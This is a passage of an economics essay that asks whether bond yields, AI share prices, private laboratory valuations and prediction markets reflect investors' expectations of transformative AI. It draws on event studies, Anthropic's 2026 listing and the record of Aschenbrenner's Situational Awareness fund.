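Thirty-year yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower fifteen trading days after the release of a closed AI model than fifteen trading days before it. Around open releases, they rose by 11 to 15 basis points. The difference between the two is highly significant, but the rise by itself is less certain, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08. Yields on thirty-year TIPS fell by 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by 7 to 9 around open ones. When Björkegren pools all 47 models, the effect on yields is close to zero.

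This is hard to reconcile with the idea that yields measure how close investors think transformative AI is. Open and closed models use similar technology, and the Metaculus forecast shifts by similar amounts around releases of both. Björkegren also finds no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved the forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi do find a difference when they add Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, though it is less significant than in their main results. The evidence linking yields to AI forecasts is therefore weaker than the main study suggests.

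Some AI safety researchers think open models are much more dangerous than closed ones, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If investors agreed, an open release would raise the perceived risk of extinction and therefore yields. This is unlikely given the probabilities it would require. By the shortcut, a rise of 8 basis points in the thirty-year real yield requires an extra 2.4% chance of extinction or riches within thirty years. If 23 open releases each had that effect, the total would be 42%.

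Björkegren suggests more ordinary explanations. Open models allow many more companies to build AI into their business, and those companies may need to borrow. Investors may also care about who will receive the profits. Either explanation would mean that bond traders think about AI as an industry, without needing a view about explosive growth.

### The natural rate

Christensen and Rudebusch object to windows of 31 or 61 days because unrelated news can easily affect yields over that long a period. They use a three-day window, from the day before a release to the day after. They adopt Andrews and Farboodi's 26 release dates up to September 2025, but correct the date for Gemini 2.0 Flash to December 11, 2024, seven weeks earlier than in the original list.

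They apply this window to their four market estimates of the natural rate. From their low points in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, the estimates rose by 96 to 147 basis points, depending on the model. On the days around AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points. The fall is statistically significant at the 10% level in three of the four models, and at the 5% level in one of those three.

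Over the same AI dates, the real yield for the period five to ten years ahead fell by about 63 basis points (0.84 a day over 75 days), compared with an average fall of 28 basis points in the four estimates of the natural rate. So a little under half of the fall in the yield reflects lower expected short-term rates, and the rest reflects a smaller premium for risk or illiquidity.

Christensen and Rudebusch also tested two other explanations for the higher natural rate. Their estimates rose by an average of 116 basis points, and news about the federal budget on 52 dates accounts for 23 of those. The estimates fell by 23 basis points around Federal Reserve meetings. This is surprising because almost all of the long decline in yields before 2021 took place within three days of such meetings, from which some economists had inferred that investors wait for the Federal Reserve to interpret the news.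 Since 2020, at least, the rise in the natural rate has happened on other days, which Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle.

An event study can detect only the opinions of people who trade soon after the news. Christensen and Rudebusch defend the three-day window by arguing that investors with money at stake quickly work out what news means. If Christiano is right, the investors who matter are slower than that. The consensus changes as pension trustees and economists gradually hear more about AI from earnings reports and at work, so the effect on yields would be spread over hundreds of days with no AI release. The study is therefore good evidence that new models haven't raised the natural rate immediately, but only weak evidence against a slow rise as belief in AI grows.

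All three studies find that yields fall around closed releases, so the result holds under different methods. The studies are not independent confirmations, though, because they use largely the same dates and the same bond market.

### Safer government debt

In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron attribute the falling yields to optimism about growth. They argue that good news about AI makes government debt safer because taxes pay for the debt and tax revenue grows with the economy. Government spending grows much less, because programs such as Medicare depend mostly on how many people are old enough to qualify. According to the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory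 spending. Faster growth would likewise raise revenue much more than spending.

They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year raises the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion, or 4%, and lowers ordinary yields by about 70 basis points. They also give a figure of 101 basis points for the same case. A 4% gain implies a fall of 101 basis points if the debt has an average duration of 4, and 70 if its duration is almost 6. They assume that real rates rise one for one with growth in the long run, so their estimate already includes a version of the effect that Chow and colleagues describe.

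This explanation requires investors to have only very modest hopes for AI. In an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, which covered 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points per release over fifteen days. That fall would require investors to expect only 0.013 percentage points of extra growth per release (0.1 × 9/70), or about 0.2 points for all 17. An ordinary economist who had started to take AI seriously might add that much to a forecast. The explanation also works only for moderate growth, because investors who expect money to become worthless wouldn't pay more for a safer bond.

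Congress could spend the windfall, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, and leave the debt no safer. Andrews and Farboodi also checked the price of insurance against a US government default and found no strong pattern around releases. This doesn't rule out the fiscal explanation, because a government that borrows in its own currency is more likely to let inflation erode its debts than to default. The natural rate provides a stronger objection. Kung, Lustig and Paron expect lower yields to come from lower inflation and smaller premiums, but Christensen and Rudebusch estimate that expected real short-term rates fell too. The fiscal explanation therefore probably accounts for part of the fall at most.

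### Why yields rose in 2026

None of these studies covers 2026, when yields rose sharply. In November 2025, investors bought ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 1.843% (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). A year later the yield was 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). Thirty-year TIPS yielded 3.19% on November 23 (*US-Anleihen*, 2026), twice the 1.6% of late 2022.

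Ordinary yields peaked in October at 5.34% for ten-year bonds and 5.69% for thirty-year bonds, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. On December 3 they were 5.056% and 5.403%, according to More's *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%* (2026). The next day the ten-year yield fell to about 5.02% after reports, including *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), that the US economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November.

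Inflation is the most obvious cause. The war between the United States and Iran raised oil prices, and consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. But bond investors don't seem to expect this to last, since the gap between ordinary and inflation-protected ten-year yields, a rough measure of expected inflation, was only 2.15 percentage points at the November auction. Inflation seems to have raised real yields mainly because investors expect the Federal Reserve to respond by raising interest rates. By December 1 they regarded a quarter-point rate increase on December 9 as certain, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

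The largest daily moves also followed ordinary economic news. Mint's *The countries most threatened by turbulent bond markets* describes a 15-basis-point jump on September 23, the biggest of the year up to then, after a survey showed American business growing at its fastest since July 2021. The ten-year yield rose 13 basis points on December 1 as oil prices soared, according to RTTNews' *Ten-Year Treasury Yield Spikes Back Above 5%* (2026).

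Government deficits could also explain the rise in US yields. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors no longer pay as much extra for the safety of US debt and sell it when the budget outlook worsens. French ten-year yields also rose by about 1.3 percentage points between the end of June and early October, and Italian ones rose by one point. These increases were larger than the rise in US yields from their early-summer level. Both countries have heavy debts, and neither has an AI investment boom comparable to America's.

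AI companies compete with governments for lenders. NDTV Profit's *Global Bond Rout Deepens* reports that the largest technology companies have sold around $220 billion of bonds so far in 2026. AI businesses as a whole could sell about $500 billion of bonds in 2027, compared with roughly $430 billion of US government bonds maturing in twenty to thirty years.

Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI. They attribute roughly 70% of AI's share to hopes for productivity and growth, and only about 25% to borrowing. This is the closest thing to a claim that bond prices now reflect optimism about AI. If yields rose by one percentage point, these hopes would account for about 0.14 points. ING has ordinary productivity gains in mind, but even if the 0.14 points reflected only the prospect of extreme wealth or extinction, the shortcut would imply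 just a 4% chance of either within thirty years.

Robin Brooks, an economist who blames deficits for rising yields, doubts that AI matters even that much. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks 2026) compares saving and investment across the US economy and finds that government borrowing looks far more unusual than business borrowing. In early November, AI shares fell as investors worried about tighter rules for data centers. Yields should have fallen too if AI had been pushing them up, but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks 2026) shows that they hardly moved. That was a single week, however, and new rules might hurt the companies' profits without changing anyone's view of growth in the 2040s.

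Ten-year real yields have risen more than thirty-year ones. If investors had come to expect transformative AI in the late 2030s or the 2040s, thirty-year yields should have risen more, because most of the change would come after a ten-year bond's last payment. Ten-year TIPS yielded 1.94% at the January auction, according to Tipswatch's *In a volatile week, auction of new 10-year TIPS* (2026), and 2.78% on November 23, a rise of 0.84 points. The thirty-year yield rose by 0.56 points, from 2.63% at the start of February. These figures imply that expected rates for the eleventh to thirtieth years rose by about 0.4 points, half as much as for the first ten. That fits a strong economy and a Federal Reserve fighting inflation, although the government's larger purchases of its own long-term bonds since August may have held the thirty-year yield down.

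### What an expert reaction would look like

When yields move after the release of a famous AI product, the trades could come from investors with expert knowledge or from investors who read the newspapers. The two groups would behave differently around advances that only specialists noticed. In April 2022 Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, which impressed AI researchers but got little press coverage. ChatGPT, released that November, reached an estimated one million users within five days, though specialists already knew most of the technology behind it. Yields should have moved more around PaLM if informed investors set bond prices, and more around ChatGPT if broad consensus sets them.

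Christensen and Rudebusch leave PaLM out of their study because few people outside AI research noticed it. That makes sense for finding dates when the market heard news, but it also excludes the cases that could show whether a few investors understood AI before the rest. A single paper would not be enough to test this, because the average yield change over two windows of 31 trading days varies by more than 20 basis points by chance alone. A useful test would need several dozen research results from before 2023, chosen by specialists who had not looked at the bond prices.

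If informed investors react before the wider public, changes in yields should predict later changes in newspaper coverage and in surveys of economists. The correlation between yields and Metaculus forecasts can't show this, because Andrews and Farboodi measure changes in both over the same weeks. Metaculus users also follow AI closely, so their forecasts are a poor measure of public opinion, and they may update slowly because they have no money at stake.

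The best test would be releases that experts and the public judged differently. For example, a model might disappoint ordinary users while researchers found that it could do much more of their work. If yields then moved as they had after acclaimed releases, expert opinion would be a more likely cause than public opinion. Nobody has yet sorted the releases this way.

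## AI shares, private valuations and short-dated contracts

Experts' views on AI should be easier to detect in markets where bets pay off sooner and it takes less money to move the price. Shares in AI companies, private stakes in AI laboratories and prediction-market contracts on the next model release each avoid some of the obstacles that Christiano described for thirty-year bonds.

### Why believers buy shares

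In the 2023 exchange with Halperin, Carl Shulman argued that people who expect AGI soon buy chip, cloud and AI companies because a dollar earns more there than in a bet on interest rates. They also don't have to wait for the public to accept that AGI is coming to profit. Investors who foresaw that bigger models would work better made money on Nvidia and OpenAI as sales grew, and could check their reasoning against new sales figures every few months.

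Quick profits also let investors with good judgment gain influence within a lifetime. If believers earn 30% a year while everyone else earns 8%, their share of all wealth grows from 1% to half in about 25 years, rather than the centuries it takes in the coin example. In 2023 Shulman thought believers still owned too little to set the price of the chip industry, even after a decade of very good returns.

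### Why share prices are hard to interpret

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think it is futile to look for AI timelines in share prices. In the companion piece to their 2023 post, they point out that a share is worth nothing if AI kills everyone, so fear of extinction lowers its price while hope of a boom raises it. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a boom that doubles the share's value to them, and an 80% chance that nothing unusual happens. The two effects then cancel, and the share trades at 0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.80 × 1 = 1 times its normal price.

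The profits may also go to somebody other than shareholders. OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and Chow and colleagues thought a government might well seize a company that built transformative AI. If a private laboratory built it first, listed shares might not rise at all. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 weakens this last objection, but OpenAI is still private.

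Their remaining objection is that transformative AI would raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. If dividends grow at a rate g forever and investors discount them at a rate r, a share costs 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. For the market as a whole, dividends grow roughly as fast as the economy. Leaving aside compensation for risk, the Ramsey rule then gives

r − g = ρ + (σ − 1)g.

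Suppose ρ is 3% and expected growth rises from 2% to 4% a year. If σ is 1, shares still cost 33 times dividends. If σ is 2, the multiple falls from 20 to 14, and if σ is 0.5, it rises from 50 to 100. Chow and colleagues cite the economist John Cochrane's view that higher growth lowers share prices in practice. But in their later comparison of 89 countries, real rates rose by only about half a percentage point for each point of expected growth. That suggests σ is about 0.5, in which case transformative AI should raise share prices.

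A commenter on the piece replied that chip shares are still informative relative to other shares, since the discount rate affects both. Christiano also argued that relative prices are generally more reliable than the overall level. Chip makers are mostly public companies, and private rivals can't easily displace them. The commenter added that Nvidia's shares had risen about 161% in under a year, as much as the bond fund Chow and colleagues suggested would gain if real rates rose by three percentage points.

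Another commenter considered how Microsoft's shares would react to its planned $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which was rumored to be able to bring in up to $105 billion in revenue. Microsoft's market value was about ten times its revenue, so the commenter calculated that the deal would add $1 trillion, or 60%, to that value, but guessed that the shares would rise only slightly. A third commenter pointed out that the multiple applies to yearly revenue, so if the $105 billion arrived over ten years, the gain would be only about 6%. The shares rose about 1% when Microsoft announced the deal, which is an ordinary daily movement. This is a weak test because investors had expected the announcement, but it shows how easily a very large bet on AI can have little visible effect on the share price of a company that does many other things.

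### AI shares as insurance

Fear of AI can also make AI shares expensive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy them as insurance against AI taking their livelihoods. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper and says in a preface that its result about when households would block AI development is wrong as written. The result about share prices doesn't depend on that one.

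The model works as follows:

1. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden improvement in AI that raises total consumption by 50%.
2. The owners of private AI companies take more than the whole gain. The typical household's share of consumption halves, so it consumes 25% less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).
3. Listed AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%, so their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level (1.5 × 32/15). Other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times.
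4. With σ at 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the poorer household (0.75⁻⁴).

An AI share's dividend is therefore worth about ten times as much to the household after a singularity as before (3.2 × 3.2), while other shares' dividends are worth less than four times as much. If a singularity were impossible, both kinds of share would cost about 9.5 times their yearly dividends. With a 1% chance each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times dividends and other shares 13.3. Extinction risk narrows the gap, because AI shares insure the household only if it survives. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

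The household would be better off owning part of the private companies that take the gains. But founders and early investors hold those stakes, and some of the companies don't exist yet. Chen finds that AI shares would lose most of their extra value if everybody could buy into the private companies.

High AI share prices in this model still require a belief that AI may transform the economy, since a 1% chance each year adds up to 26% over thirty years, but they don't require optimism. The fear of being left behind that leads people to buy AI shares also makes safe bonds attractive, and on Chen's numbers it lowers the safe interest rate by more than two percentage points. This fear could therefore explain both expensive AI shares and low bond yields, even though the two seem to contradict each other.

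The event studies support only half of this explanation. Bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, as they should if good AI news makes people want insurance. AI shares should also have risen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no comparable pattern in Nvidia's price.

### What Anthropic's price requires

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, it was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). This fully diluted figure includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees. On November 27 the price was $91.88, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). At that price, the company was worth about $1.65 trillion.

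We can work out the profits that would justify this price under some simple assumptions. Suppose shareholders want to earn 10% a year, the company pays them nothing for ten years, and it issues no further shares. In 2036 the shares cost 20 times yearly profit, and profit is 30% of revenue. The company must then be worth

$1.65 trillion × 1.1¹⁰ = $4.3 trillion

in 2036. That requires a yearly profit of about $214 billion and revenue of about $710 billion.

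This would be an enormous success, but not an unprecedented one, since Apple is already worth $5.1 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The revenue is a little over twice what Nvidia was earning in early 2026, when its quarterly revenue was $81.6 billion (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*). Analysts expect Anthropic to take in $130 billion in 2027, so its revenue would have to grow by about 21% a year for the following nine years. None of this requires the whole economy to grow faster than usual.

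Now suppose transformative AI arrives at the end of 2031 and world output, about $100 trillion a year, grows by 30% a year for the next five years. If Anthropic's profit in 2036 is 1% of world output, it earns $3.7 trillion. At 20 times profit, the company is worth $74 trillion. But with σ at 1, interest rates rise by about 28 percentage points during the boom, so shareholders want 38% a year instead of 10%, and the $74 trillion is worth only $9.2 trillion today. If competitors or governments take most of the gains and Anthropic keeps 0.1% of world output, it is worth $0.9 trillion today, which is less than its current price.

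Even in the favorable case, we can't work out how likely investors think transformative AI is unless we know what Anthropic would be worth without it. The research firm PitchBook valued the company at $1.42 trillion. If that is its value without transformative AI, the current price implies a 3% chance of the $9.2 trillion outcome. The implied chance rises to 7% if that value is $1.1 trillion, and falls to about zero if it is $1.65 trillion. Professional buyers' estimates of the company's value varied by more than this, falling from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

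The price is much better evidence against very fast progress. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks Anthropic's revenue could reach a rate of $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027. To justify the price, revenue needs to reach only about 60% of that rate, and not until 2036. The investors who hold most of the money in the market evidently don't share his forecast, or don't expect shareholders to keep the proceeds.

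### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs Situational Awareness, the best-known fund that trades on an explicit theory of transformative AI. He launched it in late 2024 with Carl Shulman as a partner, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), so its record partly tests Shulman's advice to buy shares. The fund gained 193% in 2025 and another 439% in the first half of 2026.

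The fund nearly collapsed in July, when it lost 67%. For every dollar of its capital, it began the month owning $1.60 of shares and had sold another $1 of shares short, according to the investor letter quoted in Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026). Other reports put its borrowing higher. The short sales were meant to offset losses, but the memory-chip makers it owned fell by 55% to 65%, while one it had shorted fell by only 30%. Some software companies it had bet against rose by 30% to 50%.

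To survive, Situational sold most of a $16 billion share portfolio to the hedge fund Citadel at a 10% discount. Over the next five trading sessions, two of the holdings it sold, CoreWeave and SanDisk, rose by 47% and 33%, as The Daily Upside's *Citadel's Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational's Distressed Book* (2026) reports. Shleifer and Vishny's specialists also had to sell when prices were lowest. Shares give believers in transformative AI the quick feedback that bonds lack, but quick losses may force an investor with borrowed money to sell before the next result.

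The fund's quarterly filings give only a partial view of its bets. US regulators require large funds to list their American shares and options in a 13F report, which leaves out short sales, most foreign shares and private stakes. The fund reported positions of $13.68 billion for the first quarter of 2026, but *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that $8.46 billion of this was put options on chip companies, which gain value when the companies' shares fall. The total is therefore a very misleading measure of enthusiasm for AI shares.

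The fund's latest filing, from November 16, gives its holdings at the end of September. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) lists shares worth about $530 million, including $441 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. The fund also held call options, which gain value when share prices rise, on about $1 billion of shares. All of these holdings lost value over the following weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026), and SharonAI fell by 58% in October.

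Even at its peak of about $45 billion, the fund was small compared with the assets whose prices it would have to correct. It was little more than 1% of Nvidia's $3.6 trillion market value in November, and about a quarter of 1% of the privately held US government debt in Chow and colleagues' estimate. But it can have a large effect on a small company's share price. SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50% after Aschenbrenner's November letter circulated, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*. Other investors seem to have treated the letter as information and bid up the price, much as Halperin says they should.

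Aschenbrenner's choice of bets supports Shulman's claim about where believers put their money. The letter predicts that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 and that bond prices will collapse, yet the fund's main bets are on Anthropic, memory chips and computing power. The fund has also closed its short positions since July. A low bond yield is therefore weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's view, because even he does not seem to be betting on that view in the bond market.

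The letter also shows why a single share price is a poor guide to AI timelines. Aschenbrenner expects Nvidia to sell more chips in the near term than Wall Street anticipates, then lose its advantage as AI learns to design chips. NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa* reports that, on this view, more than 400 S&P 500 companies, including Nvidia, could end up worth little. If other investors came to agree, Nvidia's share price, the one people most often use to measure excitement about AI, might fall.

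The fund's results are strong evidence that Aschenbrenner understood the demand for AI hardware earlier than most investors. The fund bought shares in the memory-chip maker SK Hynix before they rose about sixteenfold, though the fund later lost almost two thirds of that gain. By the end of September 2026, a client who had invested at the start of 2025 had about 5.5 times as much money (2.93 × 1.885), while one who had invested at the end of June 2026 had about a third left.

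The fund's returns are much weaker evidence that transformative AI is near. An investor who expected only a profitable boom in data centers could have bought the same shares and made the same money. The fund's positions also rose and fell together, so they were effectively a few large bets rather than hundreds of small ones. We hear about this fund partly because it did so well, and a leveraged bet on any industry that happened to boom would have looked brilliant. Access may also have helped, since Aschenbrenner is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive, though the letter states that the couple never discuss confidential company information.

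### Private stakes in AI laboratories

Until November 2026, nobody could buy shares in a leading AI laboratory on a stock exchange. Founders, employees, technology companies and specialist funds set the prices in private funding rounds. These investors know far more about AI than the average bond trader, so private valuations look like a good source of expert opinion.

But people who think the price is too high can hardly influence it, because they have no shares to borrow and sell short. Suppose investors' estimates of a company's value are spread evenly between $500 billion and $1.5 trillion, and the company needs money from only the most enthusiastic tenth. It can then sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, although the average estimate is $1 trillion. Optimists set the price when pessimists can't bet against it, an argument Wang and Chen trace to Edward Miller's work in 1977. They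 also note that the high private valuations are concentrated in a few firms.

Some investors buy AI shares for reasons other than expected returns. Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately alongside its listing, and the buyers included Nvidia, Google, Broadcom and Micron, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). These companies sell chips or computing power, so they may gain from Anthropic's growth even if its shares do badly. The price they will pay can therefore reflect their own sales prospects as well as expert views about AI.

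Still, even the optimists underestimated Anthropic. Situational Awareness bought into a round in early 2025 that valued the company at $60 billion, and the listing price was 14.8 times what the fund had paid. Over the same period, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $81 billion. If insiders and specialist funds had foreseen this, they could have pushed the early 2025 valuation far higher, but most evidently did not foresee it. Removing pessimists from a market therefore doesn't guarantee that its price is too high, or that the remaining investors can see two years ahead.

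A listing lets skeptics enter the market, but only gradually. Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public, about 5% of the fully diluted total, and most insiders must wait to sell. Up to 303 million more shares could reach the market on December 15. For now, outside investors trading a small fraction of the company determine its valuation, and the employees who know its models best have little direct effect on it.

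Outside investors don't seem to treat scientific progress as a reason to buy. Anthropic's shares fell when one of its researchers used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The fall could have had many causes, and investors may already have expected such results, but it is consistent with Aschenbrenner's complaint that the gap between the laboratories and the markets is wider than at any time since ChatGPT came out.

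### Contracts that settle within weeks

Prediction markets offer contracts on which company will release a model, when, and how well it will perform. An employee at an AI company may know the answer for certain, and the contract pays within weeks. Skeptics can bet against a claim by buying the opposite contract, without having to borrow anything.

The best-documented case of inside knowledge reaching such a market concerns search rankings rather than a new model. In May 2026, US authorities accused a Google security engineer of using confidential data to bet on who would appear in the company's list of the year's most searched people. Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026) reports that the engineer traded on at least 23 contracts between mid-October and early December 2025 and made a profit of about $1.2 million. The data allegedly came from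 an internal tool that every Google employee could access.

Hively (2026), in *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*, gives the total stake as $2.75 million, with 22 of 23 bets correct. This implies that the engineer paid about 70 cents on average for claims that turned out to be worth a dollar (2.75/3.95). Prices were therefore still well below the eventual payout when the engineer bought, although each purchase would have moved them closer to it. Outsiders noticed the trades on Polymarket's public ledger and could in principle have copied them.

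Someone who knows the release date of a new model is in much the same position. Polymarket bettors may have predicted GPT-5's release from public rumors, but a single employee betting a few thousand dollars could move the price in the same way.

Insiders make these prices more accurate largely by breaking rules. Google called the engineer's alleged conduct a serious breach of its policies, and the regulator that brought the complaint argues that federal anti-fraud law covers such bets. *'Survival is at stake'* (ABC News, 2026) describes how prediction markets are racing to stop insider trading. If they succeed, the prices will be less informative to everyone else, though fairer to ordinary bettors.

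These markets also work best on questions that somebody can already answer, such as what an AI laboratory will release next month. The laboratory's employees know that, but they have no such knowledge of economic growth in 2045. A contract on transformative AI itself would also need to run for many years, locking up traders' money as other long-dated prediction markets do.

### The markets compared

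| Market | Horizon | Feedback | Capital tied up | Leverage | Short selling | Whose views the price mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year government bonds | Decades | Daily prices, but little evidence about long-run growth | Can sell any day, but profits may take years | Plentiful, but dangerous over a long wait | Easy | Large investors, few of them AI experts |
| Shares in large listed AI companies | Open-ended | Company results every quarter | Very little | Available, but dangerous in a crash | Easy | Professional investors, with a minority of believers |
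| A newly listed AI laboratory | Open-ended | Company results every quarter | Very little for outsiders, months for insiders | Available, but dangerous in a crash | Harder while few shares trade | Outside investors, until insiders can sell |
| Private stakes in AI laboratories | Years, until a sale or listing | Occasional funding rounds | Often years | Little | Nearly impossible | The most optimistic insiders and specialist funds |
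| Contracts on model releases | Weeks or months | A definite answer | The whole stake, briefly | Usually none | Easy, by buying the opposite claim | Keen followers of AI and sometimes insiders |

Experts have the most influence on the prices of contracts about the next few weeks, which reveal almost nothing about long-run growth, and the least on the prices of thirty-year bonds, which depend directly on that growth. Shares in AI laboratories are in between, because investors can check the companies' revenue every quarter, and very fast revenue growth should come before any transformation of the whole economy.

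Aschenbrenner's forecast for Anthropic can therefore be clearly tested long before anybody can judge a thirty-year bond. If revenue reaches a rate of $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027, the same assumptions about margins and multiples would make the company worth about $7 trillion. Shareholders who bought at the November price would have more than four times their money, and believers in transformative AI would own a larger part of the market. If revenue is closer to the $130 billion that analysts expect for the year, skeptics will keep more of the money.
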